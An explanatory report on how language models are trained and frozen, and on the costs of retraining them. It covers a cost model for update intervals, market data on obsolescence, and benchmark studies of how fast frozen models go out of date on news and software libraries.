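# Do AI models that cannot learn after release have to be retrained for ever? The cost of staying current and how long AI capabilities last

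## How a language model is trained, frozen and replaced

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are products that run on such models. The program contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which hold nearly everything the model has learned, including grammar, the dates of wars and how to write a working program. The company that makes the model sets the weights by training it before release. After release the weights normally stay the same, so the model learns nothing lasting from the work it does. If the company wants a model with more knowledge or better performance, it trains a new version and sells that instead.

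### From raw text to a product

Most companies publish little about how they train their models. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released the training data, code and partly trained versions of Olmo 3 along with the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, so that model is a convenient example.

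The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through an enormous body of text, which software has cut into tokens (pieces that average about three-quarters of a word). At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program checks this against the token that really did. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out the usual measure of error, which in simplified notation is:

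L(θ) = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A token adds nothing to the total if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, then repeats this with the next batch of text. The model learns facts without anyone entering them, because they help it predict text. For example, it makes smaller errors in completing "The capital of Mongolia is" if its weights encode Ulaanbaatar, so the weights come to encode that fact after enough text.

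Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens. This took about nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. After about 47 days in total, Ai2 had a base model. A base model can continue almost any text fluently, but it makes a poor assistant. If a user asks it a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions on the web tend to continue that way.

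Post-training turns the base model into something people would want to use. Ai2 first trained it on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Post-training took about nine days, including repeat runs to find good settings. Training the model from start to finish took 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Commercial models at the frontier cost far more. According to Krishnamurthy, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 25,000 GPUs of an older type running for 100 days and cost $100 million.

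Developers can make several models from one base model. Ai2 used the same 32-billion-weight base to make Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct model, which answers directly and so costs less to run. Commercial developers follow the same sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes pretraining and then post-training aimed at making the model a well-behaved assistant.

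A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its pretraining text contains little or nothing. Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026 and went on sale on 1 September, so it was already about two months behind on its first day. A model's knowledge of the months just before its cutoff can also be unreliable. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a guide for customers, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data up to July 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to January 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so training data that ends soon after the event includes only the first few reports.

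### What stays fixed after release, and why

Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. The model receives some text, its context, which includes the user's question and whatever else the product supplies along with it. It computes a probability for each possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. In the notation used above, the software draws each new token from

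p(next token | context; θ*)

where the star marks the finished weights. Only the context differs between one request and the next. Inference reads the weights and never writes to them, so a model that has answered a billion questions is number for number the model that answered the first.

Companies could in principle arrange things otherwise. One reason they mostly don't is that a single copy of the weights serves everybody. In Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, on how the company runs Claude: tens of thousands of identical servers all load one file. "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded," Clinton wrote. If each customer's conversations altered the weights, the company would have to store and run a different file for each customer. If everyone's conversations altered the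 one shared file, each customer would get the effects of all the others' behaviour. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in a newsletter about AI, spells out where that could lead. Hostile users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training. (Researchers call this second problem catastrophic forgetting.)

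Testing is another reason to freeze the weights. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 covers subjects from biological weapons to honesty in more than 200 pages, and its results come from the final version of the weights unless a test is marked otherwise. The company can vouch for those results because it sells the version it tested. Business customers also want a stable model, since they build software around its behaviour and don't want that behaviour to change unexpectedly. So each model name refers to one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new name, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

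Anthropic warns that a model's behaviour may shift a little even when its weights stay the same, because the safety filters, the software that routes requests and the method of drawing tokens may all be updated. Separate products can also have the same weights, as Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 do. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, for customers whom Anthropic has vetted.

When a model is replaced, a new file appears beside the old one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives that model a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks later, and the page now lists Fable 5 as "legacy", with retirement no sooner than June 2027. Fable 5 itself has not changed since its release, but it has lost value in two ways, because the world has moved on since January and Anthropic now offers better models. Fable 5.2 is already on sale, and Anthropic's current line-up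 gives it the same June 2026 cutoff as Fable 5.1. The shared cutoff is consistent with a new round of post-training on the same base model but doesn't prove it.

### Why a chatbot that remembers has usually learned nothing

ChatGPT can remember users between conversations, but this memory is stored outside the model's weights. The product keeps notes about each user and puts them into the context when a new conversation starts.

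OpenAI introduced the feature in April 2024, when it mostly saved what users asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles the notes itself. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a much improved version, gives the example of a note that a user is going to Singapore in July, which later becomes a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. The process rewrites a sentence in a file, but the model that reads the file stays the same.

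The notes can affect later chats in unexpected ways. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes how the same programmer asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume in a picture. ChatGPT also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives, because the software was inserting a detailed summary of his earlier conversations into every new chat. He also had to restart a test of how well a model could guess where a photograph was taken, because the summary had already revealed the answer.

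Notes differ from learning in that users can open and delete them. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to correct or remove an entry, and which original chats and files must also be deleted to remove the information completely. Users have no similar way to delete a fact from the weights, where each fact is spread across a great many numbers that are also used for other things.

Retrieval works in much the same way. The product searches the web or a company's documents and copies what it finds into the context, and the model uses that text to answer. This is how a model with a June cutoff can discuss the news in December. Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a technical blog post, calls retrieval the most widely used substitute for continued learning, but points out that the knowledge stays outside the weights. The context is also limited. Fable 5 accepts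 a million tokens, perhaps 750,000 words, which is far less than the trillions of tokens used to train a base model.

Conversations do not change the model that is answering, but they may help to train a later one, along with text from many other people. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, but by default it does not use those of business customers. Anthropic (2026), in its summaries of recent models, also lists data that users have allowed it to use among its possible training material.

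### Four things that people call retraining

"Retraining" covers at least four different jobs, and discussions of its cost often fail to distinguish them. Transformer, for instance, says that developers must train a model again on everything it already learned plus the new material to update it. That describes pretraining from scratch, which is only one of the four, and the most drastic.

Pretraining from scratch starts again with random weights. It is the only one of the four methods that can change everything about a model, including how many weights it has and how they connect. Continued pretraining gives an existing model more text of the same general kind, newer or more specialised. It can move the knowledge cutoff or teach the model a language it handled badly, and it usually keeps the model's size and design. New post-training on the same base model changes skill and behaviour. Small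 updates from use are short training runs on recent interactions with customers. They may alter the whole model slightly, or they may train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen ones. According to Transformer, an adapter takes up about as much storage as a short phone video. Adapters suit narrow changes better than large new skills.

Published GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) give a sense of scale. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports them for Olmo 3. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports them for continued pretraining, and describes a model for Indian languages built on top of an existing one.

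| Kind of retraining | Documented example | GPU-hours, final runs only | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | Olmo 3 32B, shared base | about 1,121,000 | Everything, including size and design |
| Continued pretraining | Indian-language model | about 35,000 | Knowledge, languages, the cutoff date |
| New post-training | Olmo 3 32B, Instruct and Think | about 7,000 and 97,000 | Skills, reasoning, manner |
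| Small updates from use | No comparable public count | Small for each update | Narrow habits and preferences |

The figure for the Olmo base model includes one early step of post-training that both models share, and the projects used different chips, so the table supports only order-of-magnitude comparisons.

Pretraining from scratch is the stage whose place in the ranking is most certain. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another model trained this way, for which pretraining took roughly 235,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours and post-training about 4,000. Lower down, the order depends on the project. For the Indian-language model, continued pretraining took about twice as much computing as all the post-training. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which also adapts existing models to a language with little training text, reinforcement learning alone used 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for continued pretraining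 and the rest of post-training combined. Reinforcement learning takes so much computing because the model has to write out all those attempts. Morrison and colleagues found that for Olmo 3 Think the attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and that producing them used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to that model.

Final runs also used a minority of the compute in the Olmo 3 project, where 82.2% of GPU-hours went to experiments, failed runs and tuning. The share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 91% for every stage of post-training, so each GPU-hour of final pretraining came with about two GPU-hours of trials, and each GPU-hour of final post-training with ten or more. Post-training therefore takes much more compute than it appears to from the table, at least for a team that is still working out its recipe.

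A team that already has a training recipe can improve a model with much less compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that after first releasing Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the stronger model as Olmo 3.1 Think. This took about 113,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of what the base model had taken, and no new pretraining. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in AI capabilities come increasingly from post-training. Post-training does much less to update a model's knowledge of the world, because it uses far less data than pretraining and that data mostly teaches the model how to do things.

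### The question

People usually get better at a job by doing it, and their employer doesn't have to send them back to school every few months to keep them useful. A frozen model doesn't improve with practice. Does its maker therefore have to keep paying for training for as long as it wants something to sell? If it stops paying, how long do the model's abilities stay valuable?

This report first sets out the argument that models must be retrained for ever and that their capabilities don't last long, with a simple model of the costs. Experiments come next because they can change one thing at a time. They measure how fast frozen models go out of date and how much search makes up for this, then test updating a model with newer text and letting it learn from use. The report then covers the practices of companies with products already on sale, what their accounts show they spend, and what it costs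 to test a model that keeps changing. It ends with market evidence on what an old model is still worth once its rivals have caught up.

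## The argument that frozen models must keep being retrained

The argument has six steps:

1. A language model's weights don't change after release, so the model learns nothing lasting from its work.
2. Meanwhile the world changes, and rival companies release better models.
3. A released model therefore loses value as it ages.
4. Only new training can restore that value.
5. The company therefore has to pay for training again and again, for as long as it wants a model that people will buy.
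6. AI capabilities are therefore short-lived and expensive to maintain.

The first two steps are largely undisputed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* treats it as usual for a model to be used for months with unchanged weights. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as of early 2026.

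Some versions of the fourth step are too strong because they assume that new training means pretraining from scratch, which is only the most drastic of the four kinds of retraining. Futurism, a technology news site, reported on a 2024 study in *Nature* which found that networks trained by standard methods cope badly when new concepts keep arriving. It concluded that anyone who wants to teach an existing model something new will probably have to retrain it from the ground up. The argument is more plausible if "new training" means any of the four kinds, and that is the version worth testing.

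### Patel on learning at work

Much of the recent interest in frozen weights comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce the show. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He wanted the models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten and complained that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but he had no way to teach a model in the same way.

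Patel compared it to teaching the saxophone to a line of students, each of whom gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. No set of notes will produce a student who can play. Patel did find that a model improved within a session, making decent suggestions from around the fifth paragraph if he rewrote its bad ones, but it lost that improvement by the next session.

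He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even then companies could automate white-collar work within five years, because they could collect training data for each task. They disagreed about how much a frozen model is worth, not about whether its value declines over time.

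Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) came closer to the question of cost. He described the supply chain of companies that build environments in which models learn, by reinforcement learning, to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He called this "pre-baking" skills, and quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that labs spend billions of dollars paying PhDs, doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. Patel argued that the spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

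A company whose model has frozen weights may have to pay to retrain it as it ages, and may also have to pay to teach it, before release, many skills that a worker would learn in the first few months on the job.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed that only training can help. He thought that learning on the job was a "systems problem", which companies would solve by giving models much more context. One model estimated that everything he had written for the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would already fit into a single request, though he said he hadn't tried it. He expected that putting enough of a person's work in the context would look the same as learning.

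Patel objected to this line of thought in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argued that a company can't simply let the context grow as a model gains experience, partly because context takes too much storage. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, but its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of its training text, a 35-million-fold difference. He also argued that learning compresses experience into general habits, which storing text does not do.

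Both seem right about different things. Putting text in the context works well for supplying a fact, such as who won an election or how a firm names its files, but less well for supplying a skill. So the claim that only new training can restore a model's value is weakest when the model lacks only recent news.

### Falling behind the world and falling behind rivals

The third step, that a released model loses value with age, conflates staleness with obsolescence. A model becomes stale when the world changes and its knowledge doesn't. A model that learned last year's tax rules will give wrong answers once the rules change, even if no other model exists. A model becomes obsolete when someone offers a better or cheaper one and customers leave. A model for transcribing eighteenth-century letters would hardly ever go stale, because no new ones are being written, but it would lose its customers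 as soon as a rival could read worse handwriting.

*Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) makes a similar distinction, likening the effect of outdated data to mechanical wear and treating being overtaken by a technical breakthrough as a separate, more sudden loss. *Wasted large language models* (2026), which looks at AI models as a form of waste, quotes a researcher named Trisovic as saying that a model's life depends less on its own properties than on the competition it meets.

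Companies replace models for reasons other than staleness. Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 have the same knowledge cutoff, so customers who moved to Fable 5.2 got no newer knowledge. They presumably moved because Fable 5.2 was better.

A model may also seem to get worse as users find its limits, even if it has become neither stale nor obsolete. In an interview for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so".

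This distinction matters for the last step of the argument, that AI capabilities are short-lived. A frozen model's abilities don't fade. If it could draft a contract in 2025, it can draft the same contract now for anyone who has the weights and a computer to run them on. Over time, people may pay less for the draft, or what it says about current law may become inaccurate. But a company's trouble making a profit on last year's model is little reassurance to someone who worries about what AI can do.

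### How often to update, and what it costs

To see how the costs depend on each other, suppose a new model earns its maker a gross profit (revenue less the direct cost of serving customers) of M a year. This profit falls by a share d of M for each year of the model's age, so a model that is t years old earns M(1 − dt) a year. An update costs C and makes the model as good as new.

If the company updates every T years, the model's age runs from zero to T and averages T/2, so the company loses dMT/2 a year on average by selling a model that isn't new. It also pays C once every T years, or C/T a year. The total is

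yearly cost = C/T + dMT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to T is zero, which means −C/T² + dM/2 = 0. Solving for T gives the best interval:

T* = √(2C/(dM))

At that interval the two terms are equal, and together they come to

lowest yearly cost = √(2CdM)

(Shops have used the same formula for a century to decide how often to reorder stock.)

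Suppose M is $6 billion, d is 0.5, so that a year-old model earns half of what a new one would, and an update costs $0.5 billion. These are all assumptions, though the update cost falls within the range of $0.1 billion to $1 billion for a frontier training run that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) takes from an earlier estimate. The best interval between updates is then 0.58 years, or about seven months. The company spends about $0.87 billion a year on updates and loses another $0.87 billion by selling a model that isn't new, for a total of $1.7 billion, or 29% of M.

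Suppose that updates become 100 times cheaper, at $5 million each. The company should now update about every three weeks, ten times as often as before, so its yearly cost falls only to a tenth of what it was, or $0.17 billion. Because of the square root in the formula, if training instead becomes four times as expensive, the company updates half as often and its yearly cost only doubles.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expects something like the cheap case. In a comment on Patel's first essay, he described companies adding a fine-tuning run (a short round of extra training) every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. The model above is not much use when updates are that frequent. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), which gives a more elaborate theory of when to retrain, has the same limit,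 because when a system updates almost continuously, the choice becomes how much to learn from each new observation rather than when to retrain. C also has a minimum, because each new version needs testing and setting up, however little the training costs.

The assumption about d is more doubtful than the others. Zhang and colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They estimate that a developer with about a quarter of the market would keep only about an eighth of its share after a year if it stopped releasing new versions while its rivals continued. If the loss follows a curve that steep instead of the straight line, with M and C unchanged, the best interval is a little over four months and the yearly cost is about $3.2 billion, more than half of M. This probably overstates the cost for most companies, because OpenRouter's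 customers can switch models by changing one line of text, while large firms with contracts and carefully tested software can't. Still, 0.5 is a moderate guess for d.

### Which part of the loss would learning remove?

The share lost each year is the sum of a staleness part and an obsolescence part:

d = d_s + d_o

Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from new data or experience after release, would directly reduce d_s. A model that learned from the news every day would never have an old cutoff. Even if this cost nothing and worked perfectly, the company would still face d_o, and its yearly cost would fall only to √(2Cd_oM).

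| Case | Share lost per year | Cost of an update | Best interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.5 | $0.5 billion | 7 months | $1.73 billion |
| Updates 100 times cheaper | 0.5 | $5 million | 3 weeks | $0.17 billion |
| Learning removes staleness, a quarter of the loss | 0.375 | $0.5 billion | 8 months | $1.50 billion |
| Learning removes staleness, three quarters of the loss | 0.125 | $0.5 billion | 14 months | $0.87 billion |

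Eliminating staleness saves 13% of the cost if staleness accounts for a quarter of the loss, and only half if it accounts for three quarters. The savings are smaller than staleness's share of the loss because the cost scales with the square root of the loss. A company whose model ages more slowly takes some of the benefit by updating less often.

The second row is misleading because it assumes that a $5 million update makes the model as good as new in every way, which a cheap update probably can't do. It might bring the model's knowledge up to date, but a little newer text won't close the gap with a rival that has trained a bigger model with a better design. It makes more sense to separate two kinds of update. If a $5 million refresh cures staleness, a $0.5 billion new model cures obsolescence, and staleness is a quarter of the loss, the company would refresh about every six weeks and replace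 the model about every eight months. The two schedules together cost about $1.59 billion a year, against $1.73 billion with no refreshes and $1.50 billion with perfect, free continual learning. So on these assumptions, ordinary refreshes would capture most of what continual learning could save on staleness, and search would capture some more.

Market data can't easily show how large d_s is. Zhang and colleagues define every loss of value in a frozen model as obsolescence because the weights don't deteriorate, so their total doesn't separate out staleness. They do check whether a version loses appeal apart from its competitors' gains, and find almost no such loss. But their benchmark is a group of other models at least 26 weeks old. Those models are also going out of date, so the check would miss a loss common to all of them.

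### One update serves every copy

The most obvious reply to the argument is that a company can train a model once and run a million copies, whereas an employer who wants a thousand accountants has to train a thousand people. Patel himself sets out this reply in his June 2026 essay, where he says that training is far less efficient than human learning but is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar point in a comment on the first essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), calling it "learn once deploy many".

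The reply is strong because C doesn't depend on the number of customers, while M does. The yearly cost as a share of M is √(2Cd/M), so a company with four times the profit ($24 billion instead of $6 billion) gives up 14% of it instead of 29%, and a company with a quarter of the profit gives up 58%. Retraining for ever is therefore a serious burden for a small developer but a moderate one for a large developer. The large developer loses this advantage only if C grows as quickly as M, which could happen if competition keeps pushing up the size of training runs.

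But one update serves every copy only if every copy needs to learn the same thing, and Patel argues that most jobs depend on things specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, since it makes no sense to build a training pipeline for how one lab prepares its slides and then another for that lab's next small task.

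The arithmetic supports his argument. If all customers share the cheap $5 million update, the yearly cost is about 3% of the company's $6 billion. If a single customer worth $6 million a year in gross profit needs its own update at the same price and loses value at the same rate, the yearly cost is about 91% of the profit from that customer. The individual update would have to cost about $5,000 to bring that share back to 3%.

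Separate weights are also expensive to run. Patel cited a rough calculation in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that a model such as DeepSeek V3 fully uses its chips only when it is writing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A big company might have that much work for its own version of the model, but one person having a single conversation with a private version might use the chips a hundred times less efficiently, or worse. Adapters would avoid much of this inefficiency because many customers can share the main weights, but only if what a customer needs to teach the model fits in a small set of extra numbers.

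### Would companies retrain anyway?

Not every new model is evidence that frozen weights are a problem. If nothing in the world changed for five years, no model would go stale, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still train new ones, because each could take customers from the others with a better model.

In Zhang and colleagues' model of AI releases, developers replace old versions only because their research has moved ahead. A developer's research improves steadily, but each release costs a fixed amount for testing, safety work and setup. The developer waits until its unreleased work is far enough ahead of the version on sale, then releases it and starts waiting again. New versions therefore come out at regular intervals, which are shorter if a release costs less. This would happen even if the world did not change and the old version's knowledge stayed correct.

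A developer might also train a new model to do something no earlier model could. If a $0.5 billion training run raises a company's yearly profit from $6 billion to $9 billion, it's odd to call the half billion a maintenance cost. Yet in the company's accounts it would look just like the money spent on keeping up.

If its models could learn after release, the company would save some of the money it spends on keeping them up to date, as the table shows. It would still spend a good deal on replacing obsolete models, because learning from use can't give a model more weights or a different design.

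Continual learning might also reduce obsolescence by making customers reluctant to leave. Patel argued in his August 2026 essay that switching between AI models is now nearly free, but that a model which had spent months learning how a company works would be more like an experienced employee. A company that changed supplier would have to start again with a model that had not learned how it works. The leading lab would also have the most users, and so the most experience to learn from, which would help it stay ahead. In the terms used above, d_o would fall for the leader and probably rise for everyone else.

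Patel was less sure of this in his December 2025 essay. He expected competition to stay fierce because other labs would quickly work out how the first one had done it. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of a model doing consulting work would learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would probably see nothing the others had missed. If so, a smaller rival could get most of the benefit from far fewer users, and the leader's advantage would not last.

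### Skills that a model could pick up at work

Continual learning could save much more if it also made skill training before release unnecessary, because this would lower C as well as d. Suppose that half of the $0.5 billion goes on practice environments, expert demonstrations and the computing to train on them, and that a model that learns on the job could do without all of it. If staleness, which accounts for a quarter of the loss, also disappears, the yearly cost falls from $1.73 billion to $1.06 billion. This is a saving of 39%, compared with 13% from removing staleness alone. Patel's December essay may therefore matter more to the cost of AI than his June one.

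Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives some idea of what such a model would need in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Today's methods need a lot of data, which companies get in expensive ways. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A model that learned as efficiently as a person could learn from as many examples as a person sees. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would hold about 300 years of experience. It doesn't claim that a model this efficient exists, and expects that AI would have to do much of the research to produce one.

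A company with such a learner would probably still train skills beforehand, though. Nearly every customer wants a model that can already use a browser, and it would be wasteful for each copy to learn this separately, at the customer's expense and with the customer's files. Patel accepts this for common tools. His claim is about the rest of the job, and there his argument seems sound.

His other inference is weaker, that the labs' spending on pre-baked skills suggests they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. Labs also spend on these skills because they need something to sell this year. In the worked example, a new model replaces the old one after seven months, so teaching a skill would be worthwhile if it earned back its cost in that time, even if the lab were confident that learning on the job would arrive in two years.

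Learning at work would have its own costs. In one method Patel considers, which he calls "dreaming", the model would build simulations of a customer's work and practise in them, updating its weights instead of writing itself notes. He expects this to use huge amounts of computing. A company that adopted it could spend much less on training before release and much more afterwards, separately for each customer.

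## How fast a frozen model goes out of date, and what search and notes make up

The cost model needed a figure for how fast a frozen model goes out of date, which is hard to get from market data. Experiments give a better estimate, because researchers can ask the same frozen model questions about different years and compare its scores.

### Questions made from each day's news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built a test called Daily Oracle that turns news stories into questions. They took six articles for each day from January 2020 to December 2024, from outlets such as CNN and NPR. Language models wrote yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about each article, including the wrong options. The models also scored each question on seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared. The researchers kept the 31,510 questions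 that scored at least 13 out of 14. Four people checked a sample of 60 questions and agreed with the automated verdicts 85% of the time, though they agreed only modestly with one another.

All the questions are worded as forecasts. One was about which streaming service would carry the film *The First Omen* by May 2024 (it was Hulu). A model may remember the answer if the event came before its knowledge cutoff, but otherwise it has to guess from older knowledge.

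Across eight models, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, when tossing a coin would score 50%. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. These are the yearly multiple-choice scores for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
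| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

GPT-4 lost ten points between 2022 and 2023, the year of its cutoff. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost 15 points over the whole period, while GPT-3.5 lost only seven, probably because it started with a lower score. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about changing laws, cites earlier work in which, similarly, newer and more capable models often declined faster on questions about the future.

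Scores also fell on events from before the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about eight points lower on events from 2023 than on events from 2021. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data contains too much text from before late 2021, and that many websites began blocking web crawlers after ChatGPT appeared. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check academic citations, likewise concluded that the gap between what a model saw in training and what it reliably recalls matters as much as the cutoff date.

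Some of the measured decline has little to do with knowledge, because two Mistral models often refused to make predictions and Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Without those two models, the average yes-or-no score fell by 9.5 points between 2020 and 2024 instead of 11.9. The decline also did not always speed up at the cutoff. Among the five models with a known cutoff, each tested on two kinds of question, the yearly loss was larger after the cutoff in only six of ten comparisons. For four of those models, the researchers had less than two years of questions from after the cutoff.

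Questions about recent events are also close to the worst case for a frozen model, since most requests to write a letter or fix a program depend far less on recent news. Extra training on newer text can recover some of the loss, as Öncel, Ali and colleagues found in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) when they scored updated models on the same questions.

### Giving the model the news

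Dai and colleagues then used a keyword search to find five articles for each question, cut each one to 512 words and put them into the models' context. All the articles were published before the day of the event, so the models still had to predict it, but with more recent information. The researchers also limited the search to articles published up to a cutoff date, and tested the effect of moving that date forward.

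Mixtral 8x7B did better when it could retrieve more recent articles, and its accuracy dropped right after the supply of new articles stopped. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its own cutoff than with none, so a search that returns old documents can do harm. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) also examines this problem, focusing on outdated documents that override correct answers. In the better cases, retrieval raised scores, but they still declined over the years.

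In the easiest version of the test, each model received the article the question was based on, so it only had to find the answer in the text. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did slightly worse on newer articles. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations are out of date. If they are right, a frozen model reads current news slightly less well than news from its training period, and fixing that would take more training, not search.

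The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The researchers switched to newer models for writing the questions in autumn 2024, so the latest questions may just be harder. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand online discussions placed in their context, compared threads from 2008 to 2018 with threads from early 2026 and found no consistent advantage for the old ones. However, the old and new threads came from different websites, so age was not the only difference between them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) cites a finding that questions written or reworded by language models show no decline after the cutoff, even when the material was in the models' training data. Daily Oracle's questions also came from language models but did show a decline, so the way researchers write the questions evidently matters a good deal.

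In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small model, with 411 million weights, on each year's web text, then measured how well it predicted text from every other year. Error grew steadily with the distance between the years, and grew faster when models predicted later text than when they predicted earlier text. This supports the idea that language changes over time. But some of the drift comes from how web text is collected, because Common Crawl, the archive behind the data, greatly widened its coverage in 2017. A model trained on one year of web text also has a much narrower view of the world than one trained on decades of it.

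Results for large models in the same study were mixed. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer papers when matching citations to the works cited, but they did better on the later years of a set of news questions that ends in 2020. Neither result isolates the effect of a model going out of date, because all the news questions predate the models' training cutoff, and newer papers may have longer reference lists to choose from.

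### Software that changes under the model

Programming is a cleaner test because a computer can check exactly what changed and when. Programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that their own code calls. When a library's maintainers rename a function or change the inputs it accepts, code written for the old version may stop working or behave differently.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracks every public function through 29 versions of three Python libraries that scientists and AI developers use. It separates the functions that stayed the same from those that changed, appeared or vanished. It tests 13 models on filling in a missing call in real code, naming a function from its description and recalling the inputs a function takes.

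Scores on the changing functions fell as the versions got newer, while scores on the unchanged functions stayed level. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.0 on the stable functions and 86.4 on the changing ones, and the largest of three Qwen3.5 models averaged 80.2 and 68.9. The three Qwen models scored at different levels but declined in parallel, so size alone didn't slow the decline. Giving the models a description of the right function, with its name removed, raised scores on the missing-call task by 10 to 20 points. Telling them which version the project used did not help. The models seem to have had no separate memory of each version.

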